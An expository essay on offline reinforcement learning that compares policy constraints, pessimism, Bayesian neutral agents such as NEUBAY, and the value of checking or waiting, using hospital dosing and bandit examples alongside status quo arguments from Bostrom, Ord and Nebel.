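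With one proposed action and no adjustment, BCQ is close to behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to copy recorded actions regardless of their results. With very many proposals and unlimited adjustment, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. BCQ also includes some pessimism by training two value networks and giving more weight to the lower estimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on several simulated robots. In every task, it matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. For one dataset, they replaced an expert's actions with random ones 30% of the time and added noise to the rest. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while behavioural cloning did poorly. Cloning did best when the expert's actions were left unaltered.

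### The same actions or the same frequencies

An agent can stay within the set of recorded actions and still choose them in quite different proportions from the incumbent. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue that this freedom is important. If the incumbent chose almost at random, an agent that matches its frequencies will also behave almost at random, even if the data clearly show which action is best. They propose to limit only which actions are available:

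$$\pi(a|s) = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \pi_b(a|s) < \epsilon$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the incumbent policy. In the hospital, a threshold of 5% would rule out the rare drug but allow the agent to give everyone the newer one. A lower threshold allows more actions with unreliable estimates, and a higher one may exclude the best action. Kumar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the agent's loss that has a term for each risk.

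The BEAR algorithm can only approximate this rule, because the incumbent's probabilities are unknown. It compares a few actions from the data with a few from the new policy, using a measure that, with so few samples, depends more on which actions occur than on how often. On data from a half-trained policy, BEAR scored higher than BCQ, which often scored about the same as cloning. On data from a random policy, BCQ did poorly, while ordinary reinforcement learning often did well, as one would expect if the trouble comes from untried actions, since a random policy tries everything.

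### Penalties for departing

A designer can also let the agent go anywhere but charge it for the distance. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a single term to an existing algorithm called TD3. The result, TD3+BC, looks for the policy that maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lambda\,Q(s_i,x_i) - (a_i-x_i)^2\Big), \qquad x_i = \pi(s_i)$$

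Here $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action in record $i$ out of $N$, and $x_i$ is what the agent would do in that state. The first part favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second penalises the squared distance between the agent's action and the recorded one. The weight $\lambda$ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values, which keeps the balance between the two parts the same whatever units the rewards are measured in. Replacing 2.5 with 2 or 3 made almost no difference. Performance fell on some tasks with 1, which gives more weight to imitation, and with 4, which gives more weight to estimated value.

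A penalty based on squared distance from past actions can be smallest for an action that nobody took. If half the clinicians set a pump to 10 and half set it to 20, the penalty is smallest at 15.

The penalty still applies when the agent knows of a better action. Suppose every clinician sets the pump to 10, but the best setting is 20 and value falls with the square of the distance from it. With $\lambda = 1$, even an agent that knew this exactly would maximise $-(x-20)^2-(x-10)^2$ and choose 15. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this limit on performance and confirms it in a simple test problem. Its remedy consistently improved the benchmark scores of TD3+BC and similar methods.

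Another common penalty uses KL divergence, which compares the new policy's probabilities with the incumbent's. Developers of language models use penalties of this kind too. In each state, the agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \tau \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the price of departing. If we hold the Q-values fixed, the best policy has a simple formula. Define

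$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_b(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_b(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)} + \tau\log Z(s)$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\tau\log Z(s) \;-\; \tau\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi^*(a|s)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best choice is $\pi^*$, which is the incumbent's probability times the exponential of value divided by temperature, rescaled to sum to one.

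An action that the incumbent never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it looks. For the three drugs, if survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the formula gives:

| | Clinicians | $\tau = 0.2$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual drug | 90% | 63% | 21% | under 1% |
| Newer drug | 9% | 28% | 43% | 14% |
| Rare drug | 1% | 9% | 35% | 86% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the agent still gives most patients the drug that 900 records show to be the worst. Lowering the temperature fixes that, but at 0.05 the agent gives most patients the rare drug, based on only ten records, instead of the newer one. The formula doesn't account for the number of records behind each estimate, so no temperature reproduces the pessimistic agent's choice.

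### Valuing actions at the low end

The simplest pessimistic method is to compare lower bounds, as with the three drugs. Researchers call this the lower-confidence-bound rule. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, study a version that picks the action with the largest value of

$$\hat r(a) - b(a), \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

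where $\hat r(a)$ is the average recorded reward (between 0 and 1), $N(a)$ is the number of records, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. This is the familiar Hoeffding bound, made slightly wider so that it holds for every action at once.

A short argument shows what the rule achieves. Let $\hat a$ be the action it picks and $a^*$ the action that is truly best. If every estimate is within its margin $b$ of the truth, then

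$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2b(a^*)$$

The middle step holds because the rule picked $\hat a$ over $a^*$. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin on the best action, however badly the data cover the other actions. Jin and colleagues prove the equivalent bound for decisions over many steps, where the loss is at most twice the total margin along the path the best policy would take. Their proof doesn't require the learned policy to resemble the incumbent.

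The theory does require the data to cover a good policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by $C$, the largest ratio between how often that policy would take an action in a given state and how often the data contain that action in that state. For a single decision, $C$ is 1 divided by the action's share of the records, so it is about 1.1 for the usual drug, 11 for the newer one and 100 for the rare one. The guaranteed limit on the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $N$ is now the total number of records, so getting the same guarantee relative to the rare drug takes about nine times as many records as relative to the newer one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the rule can compete with any policy that the data cover well. An agent that trusts raw estimates needs good coverage of every policy it might pick.

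If the rare drug really is the best, the argument above still allows a loss of up to 77 percentage points of survival (twice its margin of 39 points), which makes it a weak guarantee. A pessimistic agent can drop a common action that the data show to be bad, but it can't discover that an action the incumbent rarely tried is good.

Neural networks make $N(a)$ hard to define, and attempts to estimate uncertainty in other ways had mostly worked badly in offline learning. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem with a training loss that produces low estimates without measuring uncertainty. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, chooses the value function $Q$ that minimises

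$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\right] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

- $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value in the state. Making it small pushes values down, and pushes hardest on whichever actions look best.
- $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]$ is the average value of the actions in the data. Its minus sign means that training pushes these values back up, in proportion to how often the incumbent took each action.
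- The squared term is ordinary Q-learning. It keeps each value near its target $y$, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.
- $\alpha$ sets how much the first two terms count.

Conservative Q-learning lowers its value estimates for actions that look good and raises them for actions in the data, so an action that looks good but is missing from the data only has its estimate lowered. If the weight on this adjustment, $\alpha$, is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is below its true value with high probability, although the estimates for particular actions may still be too high.

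CQL seems to belong with the pessimistic methods, but the paper also proves that a closely related version of the loss has the same effect as a policy constraint. It maximises the reward that the data predict, minus a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_b(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this quantity as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the incumbent. It depends on how often the incumbent took each action, not on the number of records. For the three drugs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the best policy under this penalty gives 76% of patients the usual drug, 21% the newer one and 3% the rare one. This split is much closer to that of the KL-penalised agent than to that of the agent that compares lower bounds. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller $\alpha$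 is enough when data are plentiful, so a designer can lower $\alpha$ as records accumulate, but the penalty doesn't weaken automatically.

### What changes with the quality of the data

Researchers usually compare these methods on D4RL, a public collection of records that come mostly from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches an expert. Fujimoto and Gu ran three methods on data from three robots. Averaged over the robots, the scores were:

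| Who produced the data | Cloning | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random policy | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| A half-trained policy | 26 | 46 | 74 |
| The same policy at every stage of its training so far | 21 | 29 | 33 |
| A half-trained policy and an expert | 56 | 69 | 104 |
| An expert | 91 | 99 | 108 |

All three methods learned little from random data and did well with expert data. The choice of method mattered most for data of intermediate quality, which presumably includes most real records. TD3+BC's advantage over CQL is less certain than the scores suggest, because Fujimoto and Gu acknowledge that CQL's public code scores lower than the CQL paper reports. On the half-trained data, the code averaged 46, while the paper reports 61.

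The case for learning values, and not just copying, is strongest when good and bad behaviour are mixed. In Kumar and colleagues' own tests, CQL averaged 98 on data from a random policy and an expert, while cloning averaged 4, apparently because it copied the random actions as well as the expert ones. BEAR scored only 12, so being free to change how often it took each action was not enough. In another set of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze using records of journeys that covered only parts of the route. Cloning scored zero on the medium and large mazes. CQL scored between 54 and 61 on the medium ones and about 15 on the large ones, by joining useful stretches of different journeys.

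Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies trained offline, including their own, varied widely from one episode to the next and with exactly when training stopped. Average scores hide this variation, which is a problem for anyone who wants a dependable agent. Developers who train an agent online can return to an earlier version if the latest is poor, but in a true offline setting they can't tell which version is poor until it is in use.

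The same difficulty affects the strength of the constraint. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policy constraints as the most widely adopted approach, but notes that their success depends on proper scaling. It proposes a way to avoid tuning the scale separately for each dataset. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) warns that poor records can impair these methods, and tries filtering the data before training. Pessimism also has no clear lead over other approaches. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) found that a method with no deliberate pessimism performed about as well as the leading conservative ones across 33 datasets.

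### When copying does as well

Copying can be the better method even when the data include outcomes. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if there is only one decision to learn and the incumbent took the best action more than half the time, an agent can ignore the outcomes and pick the most common action. Its expected loss then falls exponentially with the number of records, much faster than that of the lower-confidence-bound rule. For example, if clinicians chose the better of two drugs 60% of the time, the chance that most of 1,000 records show them choosing the worse one is below one in 700 million.

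When the best action makes up less than half the records, this method can fail completely, as it does with the three drugs. The agent can't tell from the frequencies alone which case it is in.

Copying loses much of this advantage when there is more than one kind of situation. For single decisions in varied situations, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule's loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$ when the data are nearly all expert, and $1/\sqrt{N}$ when they are not, where $N$ is the number of records. Ten times as many records therefore cut the loss to about a tenth in the expert case, as they do for copying, and to about a third otherwise. The rule achieves both rates without the designer having to know beforehand how good the incumbent was.

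Recent results suggest that some of cloning's poor scores came from using models that were too simple. A simple cloned policy can represent only one typical action with some spread around it, so it handles the pumps set to 10 and 20 badly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cloning with more flexible models, which can represent several distinct habits, performs about as well as many popular offline methods. On one dataset from a half-trained hopping robot, simple cloning scored 53, two flexible versions scored 65 and 72, and TD3+BC scored 59, though the best method in the comparison reached 95. The flexible versions' final models were chosen using only offline data. Choosing them by testing candidates in the simulator raised their scores to 71 and 78, but a hospital doesn't have that option.

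*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more sophisticated algorithm can't beat cloning, the data may contain too little information for a reliable improvement, or the algorithm may be fitting noise in its value estimates. Either can happen even when the incumbent policy is poor.

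## The case for treating the incumbent like any other option

An action can be rare in a hospital's records because clinicians have seen it do harm, or because nobody thought to try it. Pessimism and policy constraints discourage the action in both cases. The opposing position is that a lack of records is not evidence that an action is bad. On this view, an uncertain agent should compare all its options by expected value, including the value of what it would learn by trying each one.

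A neutral agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good such treatments tend to be, and updates it with the data, rather than trusting raw success rates, which leads to the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example, treatment B was still 8 percentage points ahead of the incumbent, A, after this adjustment. An agent that keeps A anyway gives up those 8 points of expected success, and defenders of the neutral position ask what the patients get in return.

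### Planning for every environment that fits the data

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, worked out what this position means for offline reinforcement learning. A set of records $\mathcal{D}$ rarely identifies a single environment. Many possible environments would have produced the same records but differ in what happens after actions that nobody took. Bayes' rule gives each candidate environment $M$ a probability:

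$$P(M \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(M)\,P(\mathcal{D} \mid M)$$

Here $P(M)$ is the prior, and $P(\mathcal{D} \mid M)$ is how likely the records would be if $M$ were the real environment. The agent then looks for the policy with the best average result:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in $M$. A fully pessimistic agent maximises its result in the worst environment that fits the data, however improbable that environment is. In the Bayesian average, a bad environment counts only in proportion to its probability.

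The policy can also depend on everything the agent has seen since it started acting. After each result, the agent multiplies the weight of every candidate environment by the probability that environment gave the result, so environments that predicted it well have more influence on the agent's later choices. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective generally has to adapt in this way. In some problems, any policy that depends only on the current state does far worse, whether it is pessimistic or not.

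One of their examples is an agent that learns to cross a city from records of journeys, most of which follow the big roads. A few journeys suggest that a side street is faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main road takes 30 minutes and the side street takes 20 if it is clear or 60 if it is jammed, with each equally likely. An agent that has to commit at the start should take the main road, because the side street averages 40 minutes. But suppose the agent can see early on whether the side street is jammed, and turning back makes the main-road journey four minutes longer. Trying the side street first then takes either 20 or 34 minutes, an average of 27, so the agent should try it.

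In another example, a picture tells the agent which of four doors is unlocked, but the agent sometimes misreads pictures it hasn't seen before. If it misreads the picture and acts only on the current state, it will keep pushing the same locked door, because the state doesn't change when the door fails to open. Remembering the failed attempt helps here, while pessimism doesn't.

### A hundred rounds with an untried arm

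A two-armed bandit is the simplest case for measuring the value of trying an unfamiliar option. In each of 100 rounds, the agent pulls one of two arms and receives either 1 point or nothing. The known arm gives a point with probability 0.5. Nobody has tried the other arm, and the agent considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Staying with the known arm yields 50 points on average. A pessimistic agent stays, because the unknown arm's lowest plausible rate is 0. Bewley's decision maker also stays, because neither arm is better under every plausible distribution.

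Suppose instead that the agent tries the unknown arm ten times, and that these trials reveal its rate $p$ exactly. The trials earn 5 points on average, the same as the known arm would have earned. The agent then uses the better arm for the other 90 rounds. Half the time $p$ is below 0.5, so it goes back to the known arm. The other half of the time $p$ is above 0.5, and averages 0.75. The expected total is

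$$5 + 90\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.75\right) = 61.25$$

Ten trials can't reveal the rate exactly, but this makes little difference. With a uniform prior, the expected value of $p$ after $k$ successes in $n$ trials is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, so the agent should switch if it sees at least six successes in ten. This rule gives about 60.2 points. Even a single trial followed by a permanent choice gives about 58.

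The agent can expect to gain from trying the unknown arm because it can go back to the known one. If the unknown arm never gives a reward, the agent loses 5 points over ten trials, and if it always does, the agent gains 50. An agent that had to choose one arm for all 100 rounds would expect 50 points from either.

Changing the assumptions can remove the advantage:

| | Keep the known arm | Try the other arm first |
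|---|---|---|
| Original case | 50 | 61.25 |
| Only one round | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unknown rate is between 0 and 0.6 | 50 | 48.75 |
| First trial has a 2% chance of costing 1,000 points | 50 | 41.25 |
| Known arm pays 0.9 | 90 | 86.45 |

With only one round, the agent has no chance to use what it learns. With the more sceptical prior, the ten trials lose 2 points on average, and the information gains back only 0.75, because the unknown arm is unlikely to be better and can't be much better. The same trials would be worthwhile over more than 250 rounds. A possible disaster that would lose the agent 1,000 points outweighs the original gain if its probability is above about 1.1%. If the known arm yields more than about 0.76, the ten trials aren't worthwhile.

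Several of these calculations favour the incumbent, although none gives it special treatment. The dispute is therefore about the inputs. If nobody has taken an action, the records can't show how often it succeeds or whether it would cause a disaster 0.5% or 2% of the time, and here the answer depends on which it is. If clinicians have deliberately avoided the action, that may be a reason for a sceptical prior. A pessimist can fairly reply that expected value is a poor guide when a mistake would be fatal and the calculation depends on a number nobody knows.

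### Learning without a penalty for uncertainty

Ni and colleagues tested trained agents on a similar bandit. The records covered only one arm, which gave a reward of 0.5. They trained a group of neural networks to predict rewards, and the networks disagreed roughly ten times as much over the unknown arm as over the known one. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always chose the known arm, whatever the reward from the other. Without a penalty, the agent tried the unknown arm briefly and then settled on one of the two. It scored slightly less than the penalized agent when the unknown arm was worse, and clearly more when the unknown arm was better.

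They then built NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", to apply the same principle to simulated robots. It works as follows:

1. Train 100 neural networks on the records to predict rewards and what happens next. Each network represents one environment that might be the real one.
2. Pick a network at random and let the agent act in its simulated world, starting from a situation in the records. Use the same network for the whole run, so that the agent can learn which world it is in.
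3. Stop the run if the networks disagree more about the agent's action than about any action in the records.
4. Train the agent on a mixture of real and simulated runs. Give it a memory of everything so far in the run, and subtract nothing for uncertainty.

Without pessimism, the agent needs some other protection against overestimated values. Most methods that learn from simulated runs keep them short, at 1 to 20 steps, because the model's errors accumulate. But after a short run, the agent still has to rely on its own estimate of everything that comes later. If a run lasts $H$ steps, the agent learns from the target

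$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{j}\,\hat r_{j+1} \;+\; \gamma^{H} Q_H$$

where the $\hat r$ terms are simulated rewards, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $Q_H$ is the agent's estimate of the value of everything after step $H$. Suppose $Q_H$ is 10 points too high and $\gamma$ is 0.99. This makes the target 9.5 points too high after 5 steps, but only 1.3 points too high after 200. NEUBAY routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps. To keep the model's errors under control, it rescales values inside the networks, a technique called layer normalisation, and stops when they disagree too much.

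When Ni and colleagues made the stopping rule stricter, which shortened the simulations, scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets and the agent's value estimates were far above its real performance. Long simulations were therefore limiting overestimation, as pessimism does in methods such as conservative Q-learning. NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide how far to trust a simulation, but it doesn't penalise actions for being uncertain.

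Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from four groups of tasks. The table compares its average scores with those of the best conservative method in each group. For the last two groups, the comparison is with the best method that also learns a model of the environment.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
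| Similar robots, less varied data (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY is behind in every group, but the comparison is demanding because it is against whichever of many methods did best. It set the highest average score yet on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant.

Its results depended on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with reasonable variety, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with little variety. The result on low-quality data fits the bandit, where an agent has most to gain from leaving a poor incumbent. The result on data with little variety is awkward for the argument, since the bandit's records covered only one arm and so had no variety. Ni and colleagues suggest that the networks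 may not yet represent the range of possible environments well enough. With a bandit, some networks need only predict that the unknown arm is good and others that it is bad, but a walking robot's possible movements are much harder to predict.

The researchers also tried adding a penalty for uncertainty to NEUBAY. On the D4RL robots, small penalties hardly changed the average score, while the largest reduced it from 80 to 57. But on data from a half-trained hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The best penalty size varied between datasets, so neither neutrality nor a fixed penalty was best on all of them.

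Another test removed the agent's memory, so it could no longer react to what it had learned during a run. On the four maze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, its average fell from 43 to 1. In the other groups, removing memory changed scores by only a few points, and on NeoRL the score rose slightly. Outside the mazes, NEUBAY's scores are therefore weak evidence for the Bayesian argument, which depends on the agent adapting to what it sees.

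Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by testing agents in the simulator. The rival methods' settings were chosen the same way, but a hospital couldn't choose settings like this. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for situations where the agent can adapt after deployment, and say that designers can bring back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

### Preparing an agent to go on learning

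In September 2026, Ni and colleagues made a broader argument in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent will keep learning after deployment, they argue, offline training should produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting policy that later experience can improve, rather than a finished policy. Such a policy needs to remember what has happened, sometimes explore actions with uncertain results, and correct itself when they go badly. Because it has a memory, the agent can change its behaviour without retraining its parameters.

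They give two reasons why agents need this ability. First, small errors can lead an agent into situations that the records barely cover, even if the environment hasn't changed. A policy that never learned to react to feedback is likely to be brittle there. Second, the environment may change after the records end, so that an action which used to be best no longer is. Excessive caution during training also causes problems later, because an action whose probability is close to zero may be hard to recover. Their agent would still explore only when the expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty is greater than the expected loss from taking the action, as in the bandit calculation.

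The paper also presents the conservative reply that staying close to the data guards against overestimation and, in high-stakes settings, suits the need for safety. Ni and colleagues answer that long simulations can also control overestimation, and that an adaptable agent can still be moderately cautious. Their answer is more convincing about training than about safety. NEUBAY shows that an agent can sometimes learn good estimates without pessimism, but if the agent harms a patient while exploring, correcting itself later does not help that patient.

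Another objection is that offline training only needs to provide a stable starting point, since the agent can adapt once it is in use. Ni and colleagues accept this where experience after deployment is plentiful, but argue that where it is scarce or expensive, an agent that starts with a very narrow range of behaviour may struggle to find better actions. An agent may also be able to learn without acting, for example by asking someone, which weakens the case for exploration.

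They acknowledge that most of the evidence on adaptability comes from bandit-like problems or small modifications of existing tasks. Standard tests rarely measure whether a policy improves through use. They propose scoring agents over several episodes in a range of environments, only some of which match the records. Until such tests are common, the argument rests mainly on theory. It also applies only to agents that will have time to use what they learn.

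### The reversal test

Philosophers have made a similar charge against people who prefer existing arrangements. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) discuss a medically safe way of raising human intelligence, which many people expect would have bad long-term consequences. They ask whether lowering intelligence would be good. Anyone who rejects both changes has to believe that the current level is better than anything slightly above or below it.

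Someone who opposes both raising and lowering a quantity implies that its present value is a local optimum, meaning a point where a small change in either direction makes things worse. That would be a surprising coincidence, because if a quantity can take many values, probably only a few of them are local optima. So people who oppose both changes should explain why the present value is one of them. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

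Suppose a hospital reviews each patient's drug dose every four hours, and an AI agent recommends every three. The staff object that more frequent changes would unsettle patients. Asked about every five hours, they object that problems would go unnoticed. Both worries are reasonable, but they apply to any interval and don't show that four hours is the right one. The staff can justify keeping four hours if they have compared several intervals and it worked best, but not by saying only that the hospital has always done it this way.

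Bostrom and Ord also respond to the argument that an uncertain change is too risky. They point out that its consequences could be much better than expected as well as much worse. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses are greater than the possible gains when both are weighted by their probabilities. The bandit calculation uses the same principle and has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to estimate the probabilities.

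A second version, the double reversal test, relies on the difference between keeping things as they are and doing nothing. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly cancel its effect. Most people would accept the therapy to keep intelligence at its current level. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this. Letting intelligence rise has the same result as using the therapy when there was no poison, so Bostrom and Ord conclude there is a strong case for using the therapy in that situation too.

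The tests apply directly only to quantities that can go up or down, such as a dose or the time between reviews, and not to a choice between two unrelated drugs. They are also less informative about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. The status quo can sometimes pass the tests. In one of Bostrom and Ord's examples, making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, because clothes, buildings and vehicles are designed for people's current heights.

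### Good reasons to keep what exists

The height example shows how reliance can justify keeping an arrangement that wasn't the best choice to begin with, because changing it would disrupt plans other people have made around it. A hospital's four-hour reviews might fit nurses' shifts and the pharmacy's deliveries, in which case moving to three hours would affect much more than the reviews.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, lists transition costs, uncertainty and the effort of deliberation among the considerations that often justify keeping the status quo. The metric system might be better for the United States, for instance, but switching could cost more than it is worth. Nebel also imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any transition costs, changing every sign and adjusting every driver's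 habits. Many people would then see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current side. The same thought experiment can help a designer find out why an agent should keep an incumbent policy. If the preference for the policy disappears once transition costs are removed, it was based on those costs rather than on how good the policy is.

Nebel illustrates uncertainty with a satisfied Apple user who doesn't know what owning a PC would be like and prefers the safe option. This seems to conflict with Bostrom and Ord, but the bandit suggests how both could be right. When the known arm yields 0.9, trying the other isn't worth the reward given up. A satisfied customer may have good evidence that their computer is like that arm. A dissatisfied customer who knows just as little about PCs has much more reason to try one.

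Existing practices may also contain inherited knowledge. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) suggests that people's attachment to the status quo probably has some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord consider a related argument about biology, that if a different value of a trait were better, natural selection would already have produced it. They accept this for some traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, but only if conditions and trade-offs haven't changed, selection had enough time to find the best value, and it selected for what people now care about.

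An incumbent policy, such as a dosing rule that clinicians have adjusted over decades in response to patients' outcomes, may contain knowledge that nobody has written down. The rule deserves less trust if the patients or the drugs have changed, if clinicians rarely saw the results of their choices, or if it developed to save staff time.

A neutral agent can take all of these reasons into account. Transition costs and disrupted plans count against switching, and inherited knowledge is evidence that the incumbent is good. These reasons can justify keeping a particular policy without justifying a general rule in favour of incumbents.

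Nebel's own argument goes further, drawing on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even if they could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Book of Job, for example, God allows Job's children to die and later gives him ten more, but the new children don't make up for the ones he lost, however good they are. If Cohen is right, a preference for what exists can be rational even when replacing it would take no money or effort and the replacement would be slightly better.

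This argument covers practices and traditions as well as people and works of art, so it could apply to an agent that reorganises a university or edits a liturgy. It gives little reason to keep an existing dosing rule, which is valuable because of what it does for patients. When Coca-Cola replaced its original formula in 1985, the public was outraged, but Nebel doubts that the argument covers the original drink, because it was not valuable for its own sake.

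## The case for checking, asking or waiting before choosing

An agent often doesn't have to choose immediately, though the arguments for and against the incumbent policy mostly assume that it must, using the evidence it already has. For example, an agent that sees a patient's blood pressure fall below 60 can ask a nurse whether somebody has just moved the patient or the sensor. The answer takes a minute and may show that the dose wasn't the problem. The third position is that an uncertain agent should treat finding out more as a separate option and compare it with keeping the incumbent policy and with departing from it.

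### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent is considering an action that it can't undo. The action gains 10 points with probability 0.6 and loses 12 with probability 0.4, while leaving things as they are gives 0. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 points on average, so a risk-neutral agent acts. A fully pessimistic agent considers only the possible loss of 12, so it doesn't act.

The agent could instead give up 1 point to find out for certain whether the action is good, then act only if it is. Checking first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points on average, about four times as much as acting at once.

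Not counting its downsides, checking first is worth 6, which is 4.8 more than acting at once. This difference is the expected loss that the check prevents (0.4 × 12). Decision theorists call it the value of information. If the downsides of checking exceed 4.8, acting at once is better.

The answer also depends on how likely the action is to be good:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Keep the status quo | Check first, at a cost of 1 |
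|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −10.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 30% | −5.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0 | 5 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 0 | 8 |
| 95% | 8.9 | 0 | 8.5 |

Checking is best when the chance is between 10% and about 92%. Outside that range, the agent is sure enough that the answer probably won't change its decision.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. If this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, acting only on a favourable answer yields 3.84 before subtracting the check's cost, so the check is still worth making. At 60% accuracy, that policy yields 1.68, only 0.48 more than acting at once, which doesn't cover the cost. At 55%, the agent should act whatever the answer, so the check is worthless even if it's free.

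Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, apply this reasoning to agents built on language models. They state the standard rule, which goes back to Howard's work in 1966, as choosing the check $e$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(I_e)\mid I,e\right]-c(e)$$

Here $I$ is the evidence the agent has now, $I_e$ is the evidence it would have after the check, $V$ is the expected value of the decision it would then make, and $c(e)$ is the value lost by making the check. Deciding immediately is one of the options, with $c(e) = 0$.

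An agent can improve its evidence in three ways. It can acquire a missing fact, for example by asking a patient's nurse. It can rearrange the information it already has, for example by plotting the patient's blood pressure against the times of syringe changes. Or it can probe, which means causing something to happen to see the response, such as flushing the pressure line to test whether the sensor reacts normally. Probing adds the risk that the intervention may change more than the agent intended.

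The rule can only rank checks the agent can make. If designers give an agent only a search tool, it can't run an experiment, even if it could calculate how much the experiment would be worth. In the pump case, whether the agent can reach a nurse may matter more than how cautiously it treats sparse data.

### When waiting pays and when it does harm

An agent can sometimes learn more just by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Development is irreversible, but preserving the area leaves the choice open. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should count the loss of that choice against developing now, even if they don't mind risk. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to firms.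 A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see how prices move first, so it may do better to wait even if the project's expected profit is positive.

The worked example has the same structure. If the agent will learn the truth about the action tomorrow and loses nothing by waiting, then waiting is worth 6 and acting today is worth 1.2. The agent should wait even though acting today has a positive expected value.

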